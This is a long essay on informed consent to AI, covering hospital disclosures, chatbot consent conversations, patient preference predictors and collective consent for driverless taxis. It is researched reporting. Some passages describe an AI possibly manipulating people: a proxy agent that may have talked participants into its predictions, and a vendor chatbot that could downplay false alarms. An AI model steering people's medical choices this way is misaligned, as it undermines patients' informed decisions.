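The invented hospital could cover all of this in just over 100 words, if its system replaces regular checks and it accepts responsibility for the results:

> A computer program will monitor your pulse and blood pressure for signs that you are getting worse, instead of staff checking you regularly. If it raises an alarm, a nurse will examine you and can overrule it. Of 1,000 patients here, 20 get worse. Staff find 16 of them and raise 49 false alarms, while the program finds 18 and raises 98 false alarms. We have tried it on too few dialysis patients to know how well it works for them. We can't always explain why it raises an alarm. If an update changes these numbers, we will tell you. The hospital is responsible for the program's mistakes. If you refuse the program, staff will check you regularly instead.

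It scores about 8 on the SMOG index, well below the limit that most of the AI documents exceeded, although the index suits longer texts better. *Understanding the small print*, a review of leaflets for early-stage drug trials, notes that such scores are based on the lengths of words and sentences and don't measure comprehension. "The program finds 18 and raises 98" contains no difficult words, but a reader may still not realise that most of the alarms are false.

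Three questions would show whether she has:

1. If the program raises an alarm, who has the last word? (The nurse.)
2. If it raises an alarm about you, are you probably getting worse? (No. Of its 116 alarms, 98 are false.)
3. What do you risk by refusing? (Staff are a little more likely than the program to miss that you are getting worse.)

None of the answers appears word for word in the text, so the patient has to use what she has read. Staff should also ask for her reasons, because the second question has only two possible answers and about half the people who guess will get it right.

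A wrong answer mainly shows that the hospital needs to explain again. Many competent people are bad with numbers, and it would be perverse to deny them a useful alarm for that reason. But if a patient still believes that an alarm means she is dying, the hospital can't claim that she gave informed consent to the system, even if she signed a form.

### Ninety seconds each

Li and colleagues think a doctor could do something similar in 60 to 90 seconds. After the one-sentence disclosure, the patient would get a 30-second "AI Fact Label" listing the system's purpose, its main limitations and any groups for whom it works less well. She could scan a code for more detail. The doctor would then ask her to explain in her own words what the AI adds and what its limits are, a technique called teach-back. She could choose human-only review, and her record would show what she decided and which version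 of the model she had agreed to. In an emergency, staff would postpone the process and complete it as soon as they could.

They also suggest asking three comprehension questions afterwards, on the AI's role, its key limits and how a human can override it, with a target of at least 80 percent for comprehension. An average score could meet that target even if most patients didn't understand how a human can override the AI. If everyone answered the first two questions correctly and only 40 percent answered the third correctly, the average would still be 80 percent.

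The proposal is untested, and the time limit looks too short. Reading the invented hospital's disclosure aloud takes about 45 seconds, which leaves the patient 15 to 45 seconds to answer, make a mistake, hear a correction and decide. People who are ill or frightened, or who need an interpreter, will take longer.

A 90-second explanation for each of 1,000 patients would take 25 hours of staff time. If a nurse needs ten minutes to deal with a false alarm, the 98 false alarms would take about 16 hours, so the hospital would spend longer asking for permission than dealing with them. A patient whose care involved five systems would need seven and a half minutes of explanation, and she would probably have stopped listening by the fifth.

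Hospitals could reserve the full consent process for AI systems that replace a human check or trigger treatment, and send patients the explanation before planned visits. They would still have to leave time for questions at the visit. Patients may save their questions for the doctor, who may not know the answers. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a study of AI that listens to appointments and writes the notes, reports that many physicians struggled when patients asked where their data went.

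### Does telling people put them off?

Fuller disclosure can make people refuse. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 patients of a large New York medical centre about AI note-taking for *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*. Of these patients, 84 (82 percent) consented when given basic information about the tool, and 57 (55 percent) consented when given details about its AI features, data storage and the companies involved.

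The survey mixed questions about real appointments with hypothetical ones, so real refusals might be rarer. The longer description also added several things at once, and privacy may explain much of the drop, since 61 of the patients did not want the vendor to have their data. We can learn little from the study about how people would react to an error rate. But patients were warier of AI in decisions. Only 30 percent were comfortable with it supporting a diagnosis, compared with 63 percent for writing routine notes.

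A hospital would be wrong to conclude that it should say less, because if 27 people change their minds on learning who gets their data, their earlier agreement depended on not knowing. Saying less is defensible only when the extra facts would mislead, as the number 98 might if nobody mentioned that staff raise false alarms too.

Some doctors avoid asking patients they expect to object. Clinicians in the New York study described using a "gut feeling" to spot "the patients who won't like it", and used the tool selectively. This spares some people an unwelcome conversation, but it also makes the consent rate higher than it would be if doctors asked everyone.

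Trusting a doctor is different from agreeing to the doctor's use of AI. Most of Stroud and colleagues' participants said that their opinion of their doctor would not change if the doctor used AI, and some would think more highly of a doctor who disagreed with it. For *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, Rainey, McFadden and Gill (2026) interviewed seven members of the public and six clinicians in Northern Ireland. The interviewees disagreed about whether patients should have to consent explicitly, and some members of the public were content to trust the clinician's decision.

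Li and colleagues propose that hospitals aim for a median trust rating of at least 4 out of 5. This is an odd target for a consent process, because a good explanation of a poor system should lower trust in it. The target also gives hospitals a reason to leave out unfavorable facts.

### When AI does the explaining

A chatbot could do much of the work of obtaining consent. In *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) propose that a doctor first discuss the patient's goals with her and introduce the chatbot. The patient then questions the chatbot at home for as long as she likes. It writes a report on what she asked and what she seems not to have understood, and the doctor goes over those points with her before confirming her consent.

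Some argue that hardly anyone makes a big decision alone. People who buy a house consult relatives, websites and a lawyer, and nobody thinks this makes the choice less their own. Patients also keep quiet about questions they consider trivial to avoid wasting the doctor's time, which is less of a worry with a chatbot. The danger is that the chatbot might steer patients without their noticing.

There is some evidence that AI can help with consent conversations. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of AI and consent, but AI took part in the consent conversation in only five. In a Turkish trial, patients who asked GPT-3 about coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, understood the risks better than those who heard about them from a doctor, and were about equally satisfied. In a Chinese trial, people awaiting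 knee replacements were less anxious if they had used ChatGPT.

In a Canadian trial, some men considering a vasectomy talked to ChatGPT before their appointment. Their consultations averaged 7.7 minutes, compared with 10.6 for the others, and providers rated their understanding at 8.8, compared with 6.7. These ratings were the providers' impressions rather than test results. The shorter consultations saved doctors about three minutes each, but the men had already spent time with the chatbot. Some of the benefit may also come from hearing two explanations.

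The reviewers had some concerns about bias in the trials they assessed, mainly because patients knew whether they were using AI. The models were also much older than today's. In one of the other studies, 37 percent of the references ChatGPT gave were invented. Dababneh and colleagues want AI to prepare patients for a conversation with a clinician, not to replace that conversation.

The evidence for using AI to simplify consent forms is weaker. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* reports that the rewritten forms are often easier to read, but that studies in plastic, oral and general surgery did not show that patients understood them better. In a Korean study of liver surgery, AI shortened the sentences, but reviewers rated the descriptions of risk lower. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a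 survey in which more than 80 percent of people reported better understanding after reading GPT-4's summaries of cancer trial forms, but as with the skin-cancer diagram, people may feel better informed without being so. GPT-4's multiple-choice questions may be more useful, since they agreed with human annotations more than 85 percent of the time and could make comprehension tests easier to write.

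People seem to accept consent obtained by an AI, but not to like it much. In *Is Consent‑GPT valid?*, Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) showed 376 British adults identical transcripts of a pre-surgery consent interview. Some read that the interviewer was an AI system called Consent-GPT, and others that it was a junior doctor or the surgeon.

| Supposed interviewer | Considered the consent valid | Were satisfied with the process |
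|---|---|---|
| Consent-GPT | 87.6% | 59.5% |
| Junior doctor | 96.2% | 93.1% |
| Treating surgeon | 97.6% | 96.8% |

The number of satisfied participants fell by a third even though the information was the same each time, so some must have wanted something else, presumably a person. Participants were also slightly more willing to support suing the hospital after a complication if AI had conducted the interview, but whether the interviewer had properly disclosed the risk mattered more.

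The three trials concerned common procedures with known risks, and none asked patients to let an AI system decide anything. A chatbot explaining the sepsis program could only pass on figures that the hospital had collected. If one company sold both the chatbot and the sepsis program, it would have a reason to make 98 false alarms sound trivial. The hospital could guard against this by setting the wording of the disclosure itself and leaving the chatbot to answer follow-up questions. It could also compare patients who had talked to the chatbot with those who had talked to a nurse. If more of the chatbot group agreed to the program but fewer could say what an alarm meant, the chatbot would be persuading patients instead of informing them.

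## Can people authorise AI to decide for them in advance?

A patient is unconscious in intensive care, and her doctors have to decide whether to keep her on a ventilator. She can't read a disclosure about the use of AI, answer questions about it or ask for a human instead. Any say she has over AI's part in the decision has to come from something she did while she was well.

People can already plan for losing the ability to make medical decisions by writing an advance directive, which states what treatment they would want, or by naming a surrogate to decide for them. If a patient hasn't named a surrogate, most American states tell doctors which relatives to ask, and in what order. The surrogate is supposed to use "substituted judgment", which means making the decision the patient would have made. The other common standard is the patient's overall best interests, though *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based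 Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out that these also depend on what she would prefer.

Most people never write an advance directive, and a directive often doesn't cover the situation that arises. Even when patients state their wishes, the orders in their medical records often don't match them. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which they matched only 30.2 percent of the time.

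### How well surrogates guess

Researchers test how well a surrogate, such as a husband, can predict a patient's wishes by questioning both while the patient can still answer. They describe a situation, such as a coma after a stroke, and ask the patient whether she would want doctors to restart her heart. Separately, they ask her surrogate to predict her answer. David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 such studies, covering 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68 percent of the time. They were more accurate when the situation involved the patient's current health (79 percent) than when it involved dementia (58 percent), according to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*.

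Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help either. Newer figures are similar. The review *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median accuracy of 71 percent, with a range of 33 to 100 percent. A few of the studies it covers found that talking helped. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, describes research in which such talks only made surrogates less likely to answer that they didn't know, so they may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

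Even these percentages can exaggerate what surrogates know. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 surrogates predicted whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and 192 were right. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered yes would have beaten the families. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

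kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Patients and surrogates each said yes 97.5 percent of the time, so they would agree in 95.1 percent of cases by chance (0.975² + 0.025²). They actually agreed in 96.0 percent. On the kappa scale, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, that is about 0.18, or (0.960 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951). In another scenario in the study, kappa was slightly below zero.

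### Predicting from similar people

If a stranger can do well by guessing what most people want, a computer can too. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a crude rule that used no information about the patient except her medical outlook. It predicted that she would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. In the same scenarios, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and surrogates were right 78.4 percent of the time.

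Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, developed the idea into a "patient preference predictor". As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would ask many people about their age, education, religion, health, values and experiences, and what they would want in various medical situations. When a patient could no longer decide, staff would enter her characteristics and condition, and the model would estimate how likely she was to want a particular treatment. Shalowitz and colleagues had given the example of a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If 90 percent of similar men would not want antibiotics, he probably wouldn't either.

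This approach tends to be wrong about people with unusual wishes. In one American survey, 75 percent of adults said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A model that predicted refusal for everyone would be right about 75 percent of people but wrong about everyone else. Surrogates also make mistakes, but a daughter may know that her father would want to be kept alive because of his faith. So a predictor could be as accurate as surrogates on average but much less accurate for people like him. Adding religion to the survey would help only if people of the same religion mostly want the same thing.

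### Predicting from the patient's own words

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a version, the P4, that learns about one person. Developers would further train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, on material by or about the patient, which might include her emails, blog posts, health records, questionnaires and recorded interviews. Staff would then describe her condition to the model and ask it what she would want.

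The model could also give a reason for its prediction. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that cites a 1990 email by a patient called John, about a friend's father who could no longer communicate after a stroke. John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like that. His family could find the email and decide how much weight it deserves, but they couldn't be sure that it had actually produced the prediction.

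*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that such a system faces a dilemma. If John's email exists, his family can read it without a predictor. If nothing he wrote bears on life support, the predictor has to guess from his views on other things. The first half of this argument is a little weak, because nobody is likely to search 35 years of email while a doctor waits for an answer. Software that found the message would be useful even if humans then did all the judging.

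### Checking what the patient can't confirm

If doctors stop treatment and the patient dies, nobody will learn what she would have said. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her answer. Earp and colleagues suggest testing the predictor the way researchers test surrogates, on healthy people who answer questions about imaginary situations. Researchers could also study people who are about to lose the ability to decide, comparing a prediction made from older data with what these people say shortly before they lose it.

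The output is usually a probability, so researchers should also check whether that probability is accurate. Of the people given a 90 percent chance of wanting resuscitation, about nine in ten should say they want it.

People's inconsistency limits how accurately any system can predict their preferences. Kim (2014), in *Improving Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Persons*, puts the reliability of people's preferences about future medical decisions at 60 to 80 percent. If people repeat their answers 80 percent of the time, a system that knew exactly what they said today would match only 80 percent of their answers next time.

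Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind used two-hour interviews to build simulations of 1,052 people. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85 percent as often as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues write that similar accuracy for medical choices would be much better than most surrogates manage, but they don't allow for people changing their own answers. If people repeat 80 percent of their medical answers, a simulation that did 85 percent as well would get 68 percent right, the same as surrogates scored in the 2006 review.

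The best direct evidence is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing. The researchers built three models to predict whether someone would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. One used demographic facts, one used information a hospital would probably have on record, and one used more information about the person's preferences. All three predicted participants' choices better than the participants' partners did, and accuracy reached 70.6 percent. Two of the researchers, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticised the P4. Their models learned from survey answers rather than a patient's own writing, and Earp and colleagues had not finished a P4 prototype by April 2026, so the personalised version that Earp and colleagues proposed remains largely untested.

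A language model has done about equally well on a different task. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 a patient's answers to 28 questions about cancer treatment, each a choice between two options that differed in survival, side effects or cost. It then predicted the patient's answers to 20 new questions with 70.5 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. However, the 50 patients were synthetic, generated from real patients' responses. The group's later abstract, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, adds that accuracy of about 70 percent came from data in which people had similar preferences, and that it remains unclear whether such models can predict choices when people's preferences differ.

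Developers also have to decide what their models should predict. On a BMJ blog, a team building a resuscitation predictor says it wondered whether to train it on the orders in patients' records or on what patients would have wanted. The orders are easier to get, but if they match patients' wishes only 30 percent of the time, a model trained on them would mostly learn what doctors do.

### Training an agent to speak for you

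Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, let 15 people in Singapore try out an AI proxy. The participants were 41 to 68 years old. Nearly all had a relative or friend who had been seriously ill, and six couldn't name anyone they trusted to decide for them. In four workshops, each participant told an agent based on GPT-4o which activities and goals of care mattered to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life.

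They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives arguing at the bedside. In each, they first decided whether they would want CPR. The agent then gave its decision and reasons, and they said whether they agreed and what it had overlooked. The researchers added the latest answers to the model's instructions for the next round, without retraining it.

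Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7 percent. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the web page of a team developing such a system, quotes this figure. But in nine of the 65 cases, the participant had first chosen the opposite. The agent matched people's original choices in 56 cases, or 75 percent. Choosing CPR in the two scenarios with the best outlook and no CPR in the other three, without using any information about the participants, would have matched 53.

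The nine changes of mind are hard to interpret. The agent may have helped people see what followed from their own priorities, and one woman said it gave her words for what she was feeling. Or people may have yielded to the agent, as others did to the robot that disagreed at random about missile strikes. A proxy that talks people into its predictions would look very accurate in a study like this. One participant, however, complained that the agent was "just very agreeable" and never challenged him.

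Participants imagined four uses for such an agent. It could help them work out what they wanted, or help them rehearse hard situations and start conversations with elderly parents. It could also act as a legal proxy that upheld their wishes when relatives objected, or as a proxy whose decisions a human had to approve.

Participants disagreed most about letting the agent decide. One woman would rather have it decide than a doctor or relatives who "want you to live no matter what". A man who had agreed with the agent in four of the five scenarios still thought a decision about life support was too painful for a bot to make. Another participant trusted only the doctor. Several wanted a human witness, and one said her confidence would depend on how often, deeply and recently she had tested the agent.

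Sim and colleagues favour a middle role for AI, as an "advocate" that repeats and argues for the patient's wishes but doesn't replace human oversight. Giving it the final say would require new law. In Singapore, even a human proxy's instructions about resuscitation don't legally bind doctors.

### A prediction is not a choice

Faden and Beauchamp treat informed consent as something a person does, so even a correct prediction that a patient would have refused a ventilator is not a refusal. Some critics of the personalised patient preference predictor (P4) add that respecting a patient means following her reasons, which a language model may not understand.

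Earp and colleagues reply that knowing whether a patient would want treatment helps even if nobody knows the patient's reasons, and that surrogates often don't know those reasons either. This is a good defence of using predictions as evidence, but it doesn't show that the patient has given permission.

A patient could give her authorisation in advance. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested in 2007 that people might use their advance directives to choose between a surrogate and a predictor. A woman who did so would be choosing how the decision about a ventilator should be made, without refusing the ventilator herself. Similarly, Faden and Beauchamp let a patient hand all her treatment decisions to a physician. Advance authorisation doesn't settle what doctors may do for people who never authorised anything.

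Earp and colleagues mention a more modest proposal, in which the predictor drafts an advance directive and the person corrects and approves it while she is well. This is closer to a real choice, because the final document would be her own decision and she could catch and fix the predictor's mistakes. But the directive would cover only the situations she had thought about, so a predictor might still have to fill the gaps.

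People's reasons can also be hard to guess. One widow in the Singapore study chose CPR in most scenarios, although she knew it often fails, because she wanted her children to know that somebody had tried. A model that learned only her attitudes to pain and survival could easily predict her choices incorrectly.

Earp and colleagues think the predictor should follow a patient's deeper values, even where she would have chosen otherwise. They give the example of a patient who would have refused a drip because of an extreme fear of needles. Overriding that fear seems sensible, but it undermines the accuracy tests, where it would count as an error. Somebody also has to decide which of the patient's choices were irrational, and ideally she would do that herself.

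### When wishes change

A mother of young children may want doctors to try everything, but feel differently at 75. One participant in Singapore said that if he were 88, he would "just want to leave". Earp and colleagues think the P4 has an advantage over a directive here because it could learn from what the patient wrote in her last few weeks, whereas a directive may be many years old.

But her last messages may also be the least reliable. If a woman with early dementia starts writing that she is happy and wants to live to 100, she may have changed her mind, or the change may be an effect of the disease. Predicting her preferences doesn't settle whether her earlier or later wishes should count. Another participant wanted an agent to accompany her through life like a "buddy", but she worried about letting it keep learning and still preferred fixed legal documents.

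### When the system changes

A woman who signs an authorisation in 2026 may not need it until 2041, and by then the company will almost certainly have replaced the model she authorised. In ordinary care a hospital could tell her about an important update, but she will be unconscious when she needs the authorisation. Keeping the old version running for 15 years would avoid the problem, if anyone were willing to maintain it, but she would miss any improvements.

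The new model could reach a different decision from the same emails. Starke and Jox worried that a personalised model might default to the most common views in its original training data. If so, replacing the underlying model would change the answer where her own data were sparse.

While she is well, she could answer 20 questions about life support to test later versions of the system. Developers would never use these questions for training, and a new version would have to predict her answers about as well as the old one. This test would detect a large drop in accuracy, but 20 questions are too few to detect a small one, because a system that is right 80 percent of the time will get 14 or fewer right about one time in five by chance. To detect small drops, developers would have to combine the results for many people.

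*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) uses a method that would suit such tests. The researchers gave models from four companies the same medical cases, each with a sentence about what the patient valued, and had the models rate from 1 to 5 how aggressive their recommended treatment was. If the old and new versions of a model are both told that a patient values quality of life over length of life, and one rates its recommendation 2 and the other 4, her authorisation of the old version shouldn't automatically carry over to the new one.

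### What happens to relatives

Deciding for someone else can do lasting harm to the person who decides. Wendler and Rid reviewed 40 studies of 2,854 surrogates in 2011 and found that the emotional burden often lasted months and sometimes years, as HealthDay reported. A prediction might relieve a son who fears he is killing his mother. It could also add to his distress if it differs from his own judgment and he feels he has to prove a computer wrong.

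In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of predictors, but they wanted to decide for themselves how to use them. They also worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care. The other five wouldn't use a predictor because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

Earp and colleagues would let families ignore the prediction unless the patient was known to have wanted it used. The purpose of an advance authorisation is to secure that exception. A woman who signs one because she expects her relatives to insist on treatment gains nothing if they can overrule the prediction. But if they can never overrule it, they can't correct it when they have relevant information that it left out. She has to say whether she is more worried about her relatives overruling a correct prediction or being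 unable to correct a wrong one.

### What she would have to write down

She also has to say how sure the predictor must be. Let D be how bad she thinks it would be to die when she would have wanted to live, and K how bad it would be for doctors to keep her alive when she would have wanted to die. Doctors following her values should withhold treatment only if:

predicted probability that she would refuse > D ÷ (D + K)

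If she considers the two mistakes equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If she thinks dying wrongly is four times as bad, it is 80 percent. A prediction of 70 percent would lead to opposite decisions for two patients who differ only in how they weigh the mistakes. A hospital that picked one threshold for everyone would therefore be making part of the choice for them.

An authorisation might look like this:

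| What she has to settle | One possible answer |
|---|---|
| Which decisions | CPR and ventilation, if two doctors think I am unlikely to be able to decide again |
| Who has the last word | My sister. If nobody can reach her, doctors should follow the prediction |
| When my sister may overrule it | If she knows something it doesn't, and writes down what |
| Whose wishes it predicts | Mine before any diagnosis of dementia. Ignore my fear of needles |
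| What it may learn from | My recorded interview and my emails, but not social media |
| How sure it must be | At least 80 percent before doctors withhold treatment |
| New versions | Allowed if they pass the test I left. Otherwise, don't use a predictor |
| Review | Every three years and after any serious diagnosis. I can cancel at any time |

Before signing, she would need to know how often the system is wrong, how often her sister would be wrong, and whether anyone had tested the system on people with wishes like hers. The evidence so far suggests that each would be wrong about three times in ten. Many people would still prefer the sister, who can at least look at her and talk to the doctors, but someone with no such relative might reasonably sign.

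## Who can consent for people who are never asked?

A woman who authorises a computer to predict her wishes about a ventilator is at least deciding for herself. In TDWI's *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, the technology ethicist Brian Patrick Green points out that someone who buys a self-driving car signs plenty of forms, but nobody asks the people it might hit.

### Why asking each person fails

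Suppose a driverless taxi company asked all 800,000 residents of a city for consent, and one man refused. If the company ran its cars anyway, his refusal would have no effect. To honour it, the company would have to keep its cars off every street he might use, because it doesn't know where he will cross the road. His refusal would then decide the matter for the passengers who wanted the taxis, and for any pedestrians whom a human driver would hit instead.

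It couldn't realistically wait until nobody objected, either. Even if each of this city's 800,000 people had only a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal would be 1 − 0.999999^800,000, or 55 percent.

Human drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission either. People put up with this partly because drivers need a licence and insurance and can go to prison for driving recklessly, and those rules have developed over a century.

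Patients who compete for one intensive care bed have a similar problem. A hospital might rank two of them with software that predicts survival. One patient wants a doctor to do the ranking, while the other prefers the software because she suspects that doctors favour the young. The hospital has to compare them by the same method, so either choice overrides one patient's preference. The patient who refuses the software could drop out of the comparison, but then the other patient gets the bed.

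Consent makes even less sense for civilians near an autonomous weapon. The army isn't trying to help them, and it couldn't ask them without warning the enemy. International humanitarian law instead gives attackers duties that protect civilians whether or not they know what the weapon is. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters, take precautions, and avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect.

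Approval from the attacker's own public can't replace the consent of the people under attack. *Public Anxiety Surges as AI Integration Outpaces Trust, New Poll Finds* reports that a slight majority of 1,397 American adults polled in March opposed using AI to select military targets. Even if most had approved, the permission would have come from the side firing the weapon.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an imaginary society with a taboo against letting any artificial general intelligence (AGI) affect people who haven't individually agreed in advance. An AGI is roughly a system as capable as a person at most tasks. Under the taboo, it can suggest actions to a human or work in a sealed setting, but it can't operate robots in public. Narrower systems such as social media algorithms are exempt, and a driverless taxi probably would be too.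 Even in this society, somebody has to decide on bystanders' behalf which systems count as narrow.

### Substitutes for consent

Green accepts that sending a consent form to everyone in the United States would be impractical, and notes that elected officials are supposed to look after the public instead. There are other candidates. For driverless taxis, they would work like this:

| Substitute | Who authorises | What they must understand | How permission ends |
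|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical consent | Nobody. Officials imagine what a reasonable pedestrian would accept | How the cars would affect people in different circumstances | Officials change their minds |
| Legislation | Elected representatives | Who gains, who is at risk, and what the alternatives are | They repeal the law, or voters replace them |
| Regulatory approval with compensation | A government agency | Crash records, and how uncertain they are | The agency suspends the permit |
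| Ethical conditions for a social experiment | A democratically legitimate body | What nobody knows yet, and how the trial will find out | The trial stops when monitoring reveals a serious problem |
| Citizens' jury | A small group of residents advises, and officials decide | Evidence from experts who disagree | Officials call the jury back and follow its new advice |

Doctors use a kind of hypothetical consent when they treat an unconscious stranger, since almost anyone would want to be saved. To apply it to cars, suppose human drivers kill 30 pedestrians a year in the imaginary city and driverless cars would kill 20. A resident who knew nothing else would presumably agree to the switch, because her annual risk would fall from about 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 40,000.

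But suppose the cars are bad at recognising wheelchairs, so that the risk for the city's 4,000 wheelchair users rises from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000. They would have good reason to refuse what the average resident would accept. Whether a "reasonable pedestrian" would consent therefore depends on whether the person posing the question imagines her using a wheelchair. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, and that seems right here. Hypothetical consent can help show that a policy is reasonable, but not that anyone gave permission for it.

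With legislation, permission comes from real people whom voters can remove, but those voters may not be the people at risk. In California, state law leaves the decision about driverless taxis to state agencies, and in 2023 one agency allowed the taxis to expand in San Francisco despite objections from the city's transport and fire officials. Children and tourists also cross the road but cannot vote. Even a voter who wants the cars gone may care more about schools and re-elect a representative who supports the cars.

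A regulator can withdraw permission much faster. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The harder problem is deciding when to grant permission. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a single death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

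miles needed = −ln(0.05) ÷ death rate = 3.0 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million) = 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to gather this evidence. A larger fleet would finish sooner but would drive past more pedestrians each day. The agency can't have the evidence before it allows the cars on public roads, so it issues the first permit partly to find out how dangerous they are.

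Compensation would at least make the company pay for what it learns. The United States taxes each dose of certain vaccines and uses the money to pay people the vaccines injure, without requiring proof of fault. A tax on driverless miles could work the same way. If the taxis seriously injured one pedestrian per 100 million miles, and each victim received $10 million, a tax of 10 cents a mile would cover the payments. Investors would then have a reason to care about every injury, not just those that lead to successful lawsuits. But paying a pedestrian afterwards isn't the same as asking her first, and it does little for her if she dies.

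### Treating the streets as an experiment

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the Dutch philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience with it to assess its risks and benefits reliably. He treats introducing such a technology as an experiment on society and proposes 16 conditions for doing it responsibly. The conditions adapt the principles of medical research ethics to situations where researchers can't get consent from each person.

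Under these conditions, a taxi company would first have to learn what it could from simulators and test tracks. It would then have to start on a few streets, monitor the results, expand deliberately, and be willing to stop. It would also have to keep the city from becoming so dependent on the taxis that stopping was impossible. Residents would have to know about the trial and have some influence over how it ran, and a democratically legitimate body would have to approve it. Wheelchair users would need extra protection or a particular benefit from the taxis. The company would have to undo any harm or, where it couldn't, pay compensation.

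Van de Poel also wants people to be able to withdraw. A pedestrian could do that only by staying indoors or moving away, which is hardly a practical way to refuse. A neighbourhood could vote to leave the trial, but the majority would again be deciding for neighbours who wanted to stay.

The conditions also conflict. A small trial on slow streets protects pedestrians, but it would take decades to reach 275 million miles, so it might never reveal a rare and deadly fault. Someone still has to choose how much danger to accept in order to learn sooner. Even so, this approach seems better than the previous three, because it gives the company rules to follow while nobody knows whether the cars are safe. It doesn't replace legislation, since an elected or otherwise accountable body still has to give approval.

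### Asking a few people properly

In a citizens' jury, a small group of ordinary people spend several days questioning experts and debating, then give a verdict. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, 2021) describes two British juries on AI. Each met for five days in 2019 and had 18 members, chosen to reflect the wider population.

The jurors compared three imaginary AI systems. The more accurate a system was, the less it could explain its decisions. After hearing from experts and working in small groups, the jurors voted on which system they preferred for each of four tasks: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme. For the two medical tasks, they favoured accuracy over explanation. For the other two, they valued explanation at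 least as much as accuracy. One reason they gave was that explanations help people improve their future prospects, which is more useful to a rejected job applicant than to someone having a stroke.

The kidney verdict is the most comparable to decisions about intensive care beds, because giving a kidney to one patient means refusing it to another. It differs from the American survey, in which most people wanted AI with human-like reasoning for medical allocation. But all the systems in that survey were equally accurate, so people could choose one that explained itself without losing accuracy. The jurors had to give up accuracy to get an explanation, and after five days of discussion they mostly didn't think it was worth it.

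Jurors are much more likely than voters or survey respondents to understand what they are deciding. But nobody elected them, and 18 people are a small sample. If the public were evenly divided, a randomly chosen jury would still split 12 to 6 or more unevenly about 24 percent of the time, before anyone had heard any evidence. The Norwegian deliberative poll on AI in public services reduced this problem by including 118 people. Another weakness is that the organisers choose the question, and a larger sample doesn't fix that.

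For driverless taxis, a jury might be most useful for decisions that crash statistics can't settle, such as whether to allow the cars near schools while they are still learning to recognise children. A city could agree in advance to call the jury back after a certain number of injuries, or whenever the company wanted to expand. The jury's advice would count as permission only if the officials who received it had the authority to act on it, so a jury works better as part of legislation than as a substitute.

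### Accepting a decision that went the other way

Any collective decision leaves some people subject to a choice they opposed. Political scientists call their willingness to accept the result as legitimate "losers' consent." In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether hearing from the other side makes losers more accepting. The 181 participants, Americans recruited online, voted on three workplace policies: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring, and giving priority to domestic workers.

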